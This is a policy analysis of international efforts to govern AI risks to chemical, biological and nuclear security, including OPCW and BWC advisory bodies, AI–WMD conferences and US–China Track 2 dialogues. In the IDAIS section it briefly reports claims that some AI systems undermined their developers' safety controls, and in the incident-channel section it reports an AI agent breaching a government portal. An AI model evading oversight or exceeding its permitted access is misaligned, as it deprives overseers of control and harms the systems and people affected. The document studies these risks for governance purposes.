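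### What the OPCW has carried out

The working group was itself created on a recommendation, and it completed its task within its one-year mandate. It is unclear how many of the 16 recommendations of March 2026 the Director-General has accepted, or which ones staff have begun to carry out. He would usually respond in writing to the OPCW Executive Council, as he did in June 2025 after the board's previous session. Hotchkiss, who is secretary to the board, and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and leave the political decisions to the Director-General and the member states.

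Those decisions now fall to Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland, who took over in July 2026 from the Director-General who set up the group. She may have other priorities, but she could also adopt the report as part of her own programme.

Money is a more serious obstacle. In November 2026 Dallafior Matter told the member states that about €20 million of the year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). TASS is a Russian state agency, and Russia is in dispute with other OPCW members, but it was reporting her opening remarks to a meeting of all member states. The report does not cover how the pause affects work on AI. Even if every government likes the idea, an organisation this short of money will find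 it hard to hire data scientists and build new software.

At least one government, Britain, has publicly supported the general aim. In October 2026 it told the Executive Council that states should update verification in light of new technology, including at the next review conference in 2028 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). A month later it described AI as both an opportunity for verification and a possible source of new threats (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Neither statement commits Britain to any of the group's proposals. Both gave much more space to accusations that Russia had used chemical weapons, and such disputes may leave delegates little time for a plan to modernise paperwork.

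### Trying out an advisory body for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation like the OPCW. At their 2022 review conference, its members decided to develop a mechanism to review science and technology and advise them, with a view to establishing it (BWC Working Group, 2025, draft report). A working group of the member states themselves has to recommend how the mechanism should operate.

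In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, ran a trial of such a body in Trieste, Italy. Reportedly, 38 experts from 32 countries took part. The organisers chose AI as the test subject and asked how it might affect biosecurity and international cooperation. The participants held a general discussion and then worked in two smaller groups (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

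The exercise produced a technical report on AI, which the participants informally endorsed. This is some evidence that scientists from many countries can quickly agree on how to describe a controversial technology. The InterAcademy Partnership has an interest in showing this, because its member academies would be an obvious source of experts for a permanent body.

But the participants did not try to write recommendations (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). Scientists who agree that AI could help someone design a dangerous organism may still disagree strongly about whether governments should restrict the software. National and commercial interests would start to matter once experts had to make recommendations, so the trial left out the hardest part of the job. A simulation also cannot show whether governments would choose independent experts for a real body, or whether they would act on its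 advice.

### The negotiations in 2026

The negotiators have since agreed on much of the design. A review group open to all member states would discuss new developments, and a smaller reporting committee would do most of the technical work. Experts would serve as individuals, and the mechanism could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. The review group would report to member states every year and compile its reports for the review conference held every five years.

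The advice would go straight to governments, because the convention has no Director-General who could adopt part of it on their own authority. An open group gives every country a say, which may make the results easier to accept, but it could also give governments more chances to weaken a finding they dislike.

Several points were still unresolved when the BWC working group met in August 2026. Most delegations that spoke supported a proposal on the geographical balance of experts, and only the United States did not join the compromise. Delegates also disagreed about what should happen if an expert hides a conflict of interest. The chair postponed the question of what role consensus should play because views were too far apart. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, is the most detailed public account of these talks.

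Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with science. Negotiators are linking the advisory mechanism to a second mechanism, for international cooperation, that many developing countries want. They disagree about who may fund the second mechanism and whether the text should criticise trade sanctions. Because the working group decides by consensus, a dispute over export licences can also delay the scientific advisory mechanism.

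The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) describes. It made slow progress again the following February, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). After the August session, the convention's support staff calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional, so no state is bound by any of them if the whole report is not adopted.

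The working group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026 and has to report to a review conference in 2027, so the convention will end 2026 without a scientific advisory body even if the group succeeds. The chair has warned that if the 2027 conference only starts another process, states might have to wait until the next one in 2032 to put the decisions into effect. He opened the August session by pointing to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A delay until 2032 would leave states without organised advice on such work for five more years.

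In the meantime, governments can get advice elsewhere. UNIDIR and the convention's support staff held two meetings alongside the August session, where experts presented tools that exist or are under development. One was a RAND index that grades AI tools for biology by risk, so that governments can concentrate on the most dangerous ones without restricting the rest. Diplomats can use such work, but nobody has to give them a formal response to it, whereas the OPCW's Director-General responds formally to the board's reports.

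## What do conferences with AI companies and researchers contribute?

Conferences are one of the few ways for arms control specialists and AI researchers to compare what they know, because treaty bodies such as the OPCW have no right to test unreleased models. An arms control specialist may know exactly which steps stop most states from building a nuclear weapon, but not what the next AI model will be able to do, while the researchers who train that model are usually in the opposite position.

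### What each side knows

Developers do not fully know what their models can do. They often discover new abilities only after training, through red teaming. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. A tester with no background in weapons may not be able to tell whether an answer is dangerous or just sounds technical. Someone who has worked on weapons knows which information is in any textbook and which would solve a real difficulty.

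US export controls add to the problem by restricting the sharing of some weapons-related information with foreigners. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that many companies therefore test their models only on information that the controls do not cover. A company could then honestly report that it had found nothing alarming, even though it had not tested its models on the most sensitive material.

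Companies come to these meetings partly to find expertise. Shaw and colleagues say that few people understand both AI and weapons, and that companies compete to hire them. Companies also have a commercial interest in technically sensible rules. Arms control experts want to influence a model's design and release while the developer can still change them. Diplomats need to learn what AI can do, because they cannot negotiate about abilities they have never heard of.

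### Asilomar in 2026 and 1975

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California on 8 and 9 April 2026. They came from frontier AI companies, US national laboratories, universities and several foreign ministries, according to the centre's announcement, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The centre credits a private donor with making the event possible.

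Shaw and his co-authors, who helped organise the conference, wanted to close a gap between two debates. One is about whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. The other is about whether it could help an unskilled group build a bomb or engineer a pathogen. They think many of the more likely dangers lie in between, such as AI helping a technically advanced state get past bottlenecks in a secret nuclear programme, or a nuclear-armed state design better nuclear weapons.

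On 18 June the conference's five-person secretariat published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In short, they are:

- AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
- AI must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and people must be able to audit and override any system that supports such decisions.
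- AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures.
- Developers must assess new abilities before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
- AI tools for monitoring treaties must meet existing standards of evidence and protect sensitive information.
- All countries should share in the benefits of AI, and governments should pair restrictions with efforts to reduce the motives for acquiring dangerous capabilities.
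- AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The second principle is demanding, because it would have states deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when these are shown to lower the risk of nuclear use. But the text does not explain how a state would show this, or to whom. Similarly, under the fourth principle, developers should assess their models, but the text does not name a test result that should stop a release.

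The principles are not binding, and the secretariat adopted them on its own authority. Its members reply that the principles are the first statement of a continuing process, meant to set a research agenda and open to revision. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for such a process, but do not name any of them. Supporting more meetings is much easier for a company than accepting the fourth principle, under which its legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction.

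The organisers chose Asilomar because of a meeting there in February 1975 on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might spread disease. In 1974, leading biologists had asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

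The biologists could restrain the work because they did it themselves. Many also depended on the same public funder, which could withdraw a grant from a laboratory that broke the rules. They were competing for discoveries, but a delay of some months did not threaten to close their laboratories. Even so, the 1976 rules were voluntary for private companies.

AI companies compete for customers and investors, which makes restraint more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each have a model that might help people design weapons, and each could delay its release by six months to make it safer. If both wait, each loses $100 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $500 million because its customers go to the other. A company that values the extra safety at $300 million would wait if its rival did, but not alone. Each could promise to wait, but whichever broke the promise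 would win the other's customers, so both would want a way to check that the other was waiting and a penalty for cheating.

The companies seem to see their position in much the same way. The biologists of 1974 were able to call their pause without government help. In July 2026, however, Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single AI company could credibly slow down alone, and that AI laboratories wanted government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

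Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). The Asilomar conference opened the next day, so the restriction cannot be credited to the conference. Limiting who may use a finished model is also a smaller sacrifice than not building it.

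### The 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures

Companies can more easily accept steps that leave them free to develop their products. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, part of the University of California, held a workshop to find confidence-building measures for AI. The 23 named authors of its proceedings came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and several think tanks. None gave a Chinese affiliation. They proposed seven measures:

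| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness | Who can do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Rivals call each other to ask whether a person or a machine caused an incident | The other side may not answer | States; Washington announced an AI incident channel with Beijing in September |
| Incident sharing | Companies and governments report failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident | Companies report some incidents; military ones need states |
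| System cards | A developer publishes a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them | Normal practice at leading Western companies |
| Content provenance and watermarks | A file carries a record or hidden signal of its origin | People can remove or fake many watermarks | Companies use them unevenly; states would have to commit to them in diplomacy |
| Collaborative red teaming | Several organisations test the same model together | It may expose secrets | Companies already use outside testers; rival states would have to agree to take part |
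| Table-top exercises | Participants act out an imagined crisis | The lessons may stay with those in the room | Experts can run them, but military crises need officials |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Companies exchange tests and examples of requests that models should refuse | They cover only known dangers | Companies can share public information; controlled weapons data needs government permission |

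The argument for hotlines is that software can make it unclear who decided what. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but kept this to himself because he thought the radar system on the *Vincennes* was more reliable than his own judgement. A hotline cannot prevent that kind of error, but it lets a government quickly explain that it did not intend an attack. It works only if the other side answers, and the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

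A case from July 2026 shows why AI companies need to share information about incidents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing, Fortune reported. With an agreed place to report such events, the companies might have put their observations together sooner. Shoker and colleagues suggest a body like the emergency response teams that already deal with cyberattacks. They could not determine what would motivate companies to join, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

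System cards have spread because a company can publish one without giving outsiders its model. But without the model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests. A card may also describe the base model, while the public can use only a version with extra safety training. Rival states might want to exaggerate or understate what their models can do, so the workshop's participants wanted joint red teaming to support the cards. Even from an accurate card for a commercial model, a rival would learn little about how an army had adapted it.

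Provenance records and watermarks address the danger that a fake could inflame a crisis. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A provenance record is information about a file's origin and later edits, attached to the file using cryptography. A watermark is a hidden pattern, such as an unlikely sequence of words, that a detector can recognise. Rewriting a text can remove its watermark, and ordinary compression can destroy some image watermarks. A government could reassure others by promising to label its own AI-generated material, although a state that wants to deceive will not label its fakes.

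Critics can fairly object that OpenAI helped choose measures that would apply to it. None of the seven measures would stop a company from training or selling a model. However, the proceedings openly discuss the proposals' weaknesses. Company influence could do more harm in the details of a rule. Shoker and colleagues note that small developers may lack the money for watermarking, so a requirement that a large company could easily meet might burden its smaller competitors.

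Shaw and colleagues defend the companies' role by arguing that states no longer dominate such technologies as they once did, and that early cooperation offers the best chance of technically sound rules. They are right that governments need the companies' knowledge, but a government can question a company's experts without letting them decide the rules.

### What governments would accept

In May 2024 UNIDIR asked diplomats from all of the United Nations' regional groups to score a list of ten measures. The scale ran from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and expected impact. Puscas had drawn up the list for states, so it included steps that no company could take, such as talks between armed forces. It overlapped with the 2023 list on sharing methods for testing AI. These were some of the average scores:

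| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Promote Track 2 exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

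The diplomats expected the most from agreements on high-risk uses, which might include promises not to use AI for certain purposes. They found these agreements somewhat less acceptable than exchanges between scientists, possibly because such exchanges don't commit governments to anything, and Puscas suggests a similar explanation. Military talks did well on both expected benefit and acceptability, perhaps because they deal with serious risks without requiring a promise.

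Differences of a tenth or two mean little in a survey of one workshop, and Puscas treats the results as illustrative. UNIDIR also organises exchanges of the kind that scored well. Still, the low score for a new UN group makes sense, because small delegations already struggle to staff existing meetings and some diplomats worried about duplicating other talks.

### Red lines from Chinese and Western scientists

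The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have come closer to proposing limits. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum hosts the meetings, and two of its staff co-wrote the study of technical cooperation between rivals. Later rounds took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in 2026, London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

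In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Other red lines concerned seeking power, deceiving developers and carrying out cyberattacks.

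Someone would have to define "substantially" before the weapons rule could be used as a threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons-planning task using ordinary internet searches, and 15% do so with a model's help. The model raised the success rate by half, but by only five percentage points. Scientists who agree on the red line could still disagree about whether this model had crossed it.

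Six months later, in Venice, the scientists proposed a way to enforce the red lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross these lines, and countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards. A company that ignored the rules would then lose customers, which would reverse the incentive that makes restraint so difficult. Only governments could impose such a condition, and they would need reliable tests first, so the scientists also called for research on verification.

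The Shanghai statement of July 2025 added that some existing AI systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their developers' safety controls. It again called for red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. The London declaration of 2026 deals with the loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

People from several companies, including Anthropic, ByteDance, Zhipu and Stepfun, have signed at least one of the statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories for the first four meetings, and none signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Employees' signatures do not commit their companies, but they show that researchers working for competitors in China and the United States can agree on a description of the danger.

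On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists also presented the red lines directly to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The officials would probably have been polite to famous guests in any case. Chinese leaders also had their own advisers. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control. The newsletter comes from Concordia AI, whose founder signed the Shanghai statement. The dialogues may have reinforced a concern that Chinese leaders were already hearing from other sources.

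### Who is missing from the room

UNIDIR held its second global conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists Kenya's technology envoy, a researcher from the University of Nairobi, and speakers from Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan and Jamaica. Chinese and Russian diplomats took part in the closing discussions. Palantir, Helsing, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco sent speakers, but the agenda lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

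The programme for the Asilomar conference, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or China. In a session on international perspectives, three experts from American institutions spoke about South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia. The audience may have been more varied than the speakers.

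This affects which problems people discuss. Speakers in Geneva examined Africa's dependence on AI infrastructure and the danger that badly governed military AI poses to small island states. The Asilomar programme has no session on either subject. Brookings reports that in separate UN consultations in 2026, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Diplomats at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop also asked for it. Companies and weapons experts who draft rules among themselves could easily overlook a demand that many governments consider essential, and those governments might then not adopt the rules.

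The Asilomar organisers accept much of this criticism. Shaw and colleagues write that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy and probably reproduce old inequalities. They plan a second conference with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in April 2027. UNIDIR already builds most of its own programme from an open call for proposals. It claims that its 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide", but reach is a poor measure of how many people attended or what they learned.

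UNIDIR has better access to governments than the Asilomar organisers. Its June conference in Geneva directly followed informal talks there among states on military AI, so diplomats could attend both. UNIDIR (2026) says its conferences feed into official discussions, but it does not name a government that changed its position as a result. UNIDIR is also working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI. The 2027 meeting could bring together the governments that went to Geneva and the companies that went to California. This would depend on someone paying for participants from poorer countries to travel, and on the companies sending people who know what their unreleased models can do.

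## What have unofficial dialogues between rival powers on military AI achieved?

Armed forces rarely discuss their own AI at open conferences, and the companies that attend cannot speak for them. Since about 2018, small groups of American and Chinese experts have met in private to talk about AI in weapons and nuclear command, and other groups have brought in Europeans and Russians. These groups have produced a glossary, draft standards and lists of shared risks. Some participants claim part of the credit for the American and Chinese presidents' statement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted that principle two years earlier. The unofficial talks may have helped China accept the wording, but nobody has published evidence from inside either government that they made the difference.

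### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best documented of these dialogues grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about regular talks on AI and national security. Fu chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which became the Chinese host.

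The two teams first met that October. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds of talks, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Several members described the work that month at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

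Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2025, had been the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden. His colleagues included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety body. The Chinese side included Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, the cybersecurity specialist Lu Chuanying, and Dong Ting, who worked on the glossary. CISS also consulted more than 20 other Chinese experts, who met between rounds.

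For the first few years the teams published nothing. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on agreed topics and sent them to the other. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. An army that believes its rival does not understand these failures, he argues, will expect the rival to rush its weapons into service and will be tempted to skip its own safety tests to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts know about the same failures removes one reason to rush. However, it shows only what the experts know, and the office that buys weapons may ignore those experts.

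Schneider's scenarios began as short hypothetical cases meant to get people away from their prepared remarks. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the country at fault was China or the United States. The first set covered AI and nuclear use, which the teams found they could discuss. Others covered AI-generated disinformation and the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in a war that an AI error was about to make worse. The two teams also took turns writing the scenarios, so each could see which dangers most worried the other.

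Lu recalled that almost everyone who played wanted to keep humans in control. This is unsurprising, because Schneider designed the games around accidents that neither government would want. She acknowledged that her account of the games was optimistic, and that they had also exposed misunderstandings and real disagreements. Such games cannot show what a general would do if an AI system offered a real advantage over the enemy.

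By spring 2024 the experts had agreed on three points. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. These weapons should also operate under appropriate human oversight, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two points leave much undecided, since for almost any weapon the two governments could disagree about what oversight is appropriate.

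The teams still disagreed on other subjects. The Chinese experts were more sceptical that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese tradition that treats knowledge as something people accumulate through experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products. Looking back on the five years, Xiao listed two achievements, mutual understanding and trust among the experts. Xiao added that tension between the two governments had limited the experts' progress, and that each new round of sanctions made it harder to meet.

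### Why the two sides needed a glossary

Early on, the teams noticed that they were using the same words for different things, so they set up a working group on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the group's first six terms, including "lethality", "unmanned systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings and CISS published the glossary that August. Xiao said they had been encouraged to try by the five nuclear powers' glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

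The authors compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than looking for a vague one that both sides could sign. This is useful because the two governments can mean different things by the same term, such as "autonomous weapons system". The Pentagon's policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. China gave a much narrower description to United Nations talks on these weapons in 2018. Among other things, a lethal autonomous weapon had to operate without human intervention for its entire task and be impossible to stop once it had started.

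A drone that searches an area for enemy radar and attacks whatever it finds, while its operator can still call it back, is autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese one. If both presidents promised not to use autonomous weapons, China could keep the drone in good faith and the United States could accuse it of cheating. Negotiators who had read both definitions would know that they first had to agree on whether a weapon that can be recalled counts as autonomous.

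A glossary or a better translation cannot settle the definition for governments, because a narrow one suits a government that wants to support a ban without giving up its own weapons. Dong claimed only that when members of the working group discussed "meaningful human control", they were trying to find out why their definitions differed as well as whether they could agree on one.

### Thailand, Europe and the five nuclear powers

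A separate group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official, did not want to be named.

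This group began discussing AI in about 2018. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, it was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It then discussed the testing of military AI. In one role-play, an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of a software error. The participants soon realised that in a relationship as tense as the one between China and the United States, nobody would believe it was an accident.

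To deal with this problem, the group drafted standards for investigating such incidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the standards would aim to assure a rival that the owner had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The Americans hoped to complete the draft in Thailand, and they discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before the trip and expected to brief them again afterwards. The Americans gave these interviews before the meeting, so it is unclear whether the Chinese participants accepted the standards or either military used them.

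The discussions were not always friendly. The former official recalled that a Chinese official astonished the Americans by suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that a safety level of 75% would be enough. If the Chinese official was still in office, the meeting was Track 1.5, although the participants called it Track 2. The group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

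CISS has also worked with Europeans, holding four dialogues between 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The aim was to identify the risks of military AI and find measures that could prevent an unintended war. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the results. The experts worked through two scenarios. In one, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no agreed way of communicating about it. The other concerned who is responsible when an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land.

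Participants favoured introducing confidence-building measures in stages. States would first address basic technical problems, such as bias and unreliability, and explain their different technical approaches to one another. They would also exchange information to respond to incidents in time. The experts thought that militaries might need to slow some AI-assisted decisions to leave room for human judgement. This advice is sensible, but the summary does not specify who would contact whom after an incident, or how quickly.

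The organisers recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers in future, which suggests that they wanted a closer connection to government. CISS already has such a connection, because it carries out research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. This makes officials in Beijing more likely to hear about its dialogues, though it may also make its scholars more careful about what they say.

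The most specialised series dealt with AI in nuclear command and control. From 2022 to 2024 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought together people from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Normandy for Peace supported the work. The series included four in-person roundtables, online meetings, and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors.

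According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the December 2024 roundtable discussed three principles: humans should keep control of all nuclear decisions, AI tools should be explainable to their users, and the tools' use should follow international humanitarian law. Under the first principle, if a state uses AI to detect threats, its officers should be able to compare the result with another source.

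Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack on one day in every 1,000, or about once every three years, and a second warning system has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only once in a million days, or about once every 2,700 years. But if both use data from the same satellite, one fault could cause both to give a false alarm, and the second system would add little protection.

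The participants also considered transparency but doubted it was practical, because outsiders would need robust ways to verify what a state disclosed. So although they proposed that states check AI warnings, they had no way for a rival to confirm that the checks took place.

### Did unofficial talks lead to the Lima statement?

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This affirmation is the strongest claim of success for unofficial dialogue on military AI, because experts from both countries had already agreed on almost the same words.

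| Date | What happened | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue starts | Experts |
| October 2022 | The US nuclear strategy commits to human involvement in decisions on nuclear use | US government |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to start official talks on AI | Presidents |
| Spring 2024 | Brookings announces that both teams of experts want humans to control the final nuclear decision | Experts |
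| May 2024 | Officials discuss AI in Geneva, and experts meet in Thailand at about the same time | Both governments and, separately, experts |
| August 2024 | Brookings and CISS publish their glossary | Experts |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi issue the Lima statement | Presidents |
| December 2024 | Experts from the five nuclear powers discuss how to make it work | Experts and officials |

Shanahan made the boldest claim, telling KPBS that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Kahl was more cautious at the Brookings event, where he said that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the mining billionaire who founded Minderoo and helped pay for the talks, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

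Forrest's version does not fit the dates, because the experts had agreed on human control months before they published the glossary. The glossary may have helped officials find precise wording, but it cannot have been the source of the principle.

The anonymous participant in Thailand also thinks AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the previous summit, in November 2023, if unofficial talks had not first made officials comfortable with such a complicated subject. That may be true of some officials, but the presidents had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had been available for a year by then, and Chinese and American representatives had attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier.

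The biggest difficulty for Shanahan's claim is that the principle was already American policy. In its nuclear strategy of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment together that summer. Kahl, who was in charge of Pentagon policy at the time, later joined the dialogue. The experts could therefore as easily have got the idea from the US government as the other way round. Unofficial talks were not needed to persuade Washington, so the main question is why China agreed.

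American officials had also asked China directly. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment the three Western powers had made. In its summary of the Lima meeting, the White House introduced the passage on AI by mentioning the two governments' own dialogue and their support for each other's United Nations resolutions. It did not credit unofficial talks, though governments seldom do in such summaries.

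China may also have agreed because the promise required it to give up little. Its leaders keep tight control over nuclear weapons and would probably not want a machine to decide on their use. The statement does not provide for inspections or limit the use of AI in early warning, where it could influence a human decision without replacing it. Biden was also about to leave office, so both presidents may have wanted something modest to announce at their last meeting.

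The order of events fits Shanahan's account, but it would be the same if the governments had reached the agreement by themselves. Better evidence would be an explanation of how the experts' work was used from an official in office at the time, particularly a Chinese one. Sarah Beran, then the White House's top China official, has given that kind of account of the talks on restoring military contacts. In the KPBS report, however, only Shanahan, not Beran, credits unofficial dialogue with the nuclear statement.

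By 2024 China had experts who had discussed this principle with Americans for years and could tell their government what the United States meant by it. That probably made the wording easier to accept, but it is unknown whether Xi would have refused it without them.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Under President Trump, the two governments later agreed on more practical steps. At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Beijing kept the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the date of the next exchange, which the Americans promised "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

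Unofficial groups had proposed similar measures well before this. The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop recommended crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. In spring 2024 Brookings asked which channels the two governments should use if a deepfake from one country began to spread in the other. The experts in Thailand worked on investigating accidents, and the China–Europe series called for timely communication about them.

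These groups came first, but that does not mean they were the cause. Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, so any official could have had the same idea. Events in the summer of 2026 also made it much more urgent. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar intrusion into a Chinese system could easily have looked like an American attack.

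The officials in charge were also not the ones these experts usually advise. The first exchange took place during trade negotiations days before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would meet, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Experts who had spent years building contacts with diplomats and defence officials may have had little influence on a process run by economic officials.

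Some participants told KPBS before the summit that the Trump administration was less engaged with unofficial dialogues than its predecessors. Beran, whose organisation was preparing its next meeting, wanted to use whatever the presidents said as a starting point. In this case, the experts seem to have followed the governments at least as much as they led them.

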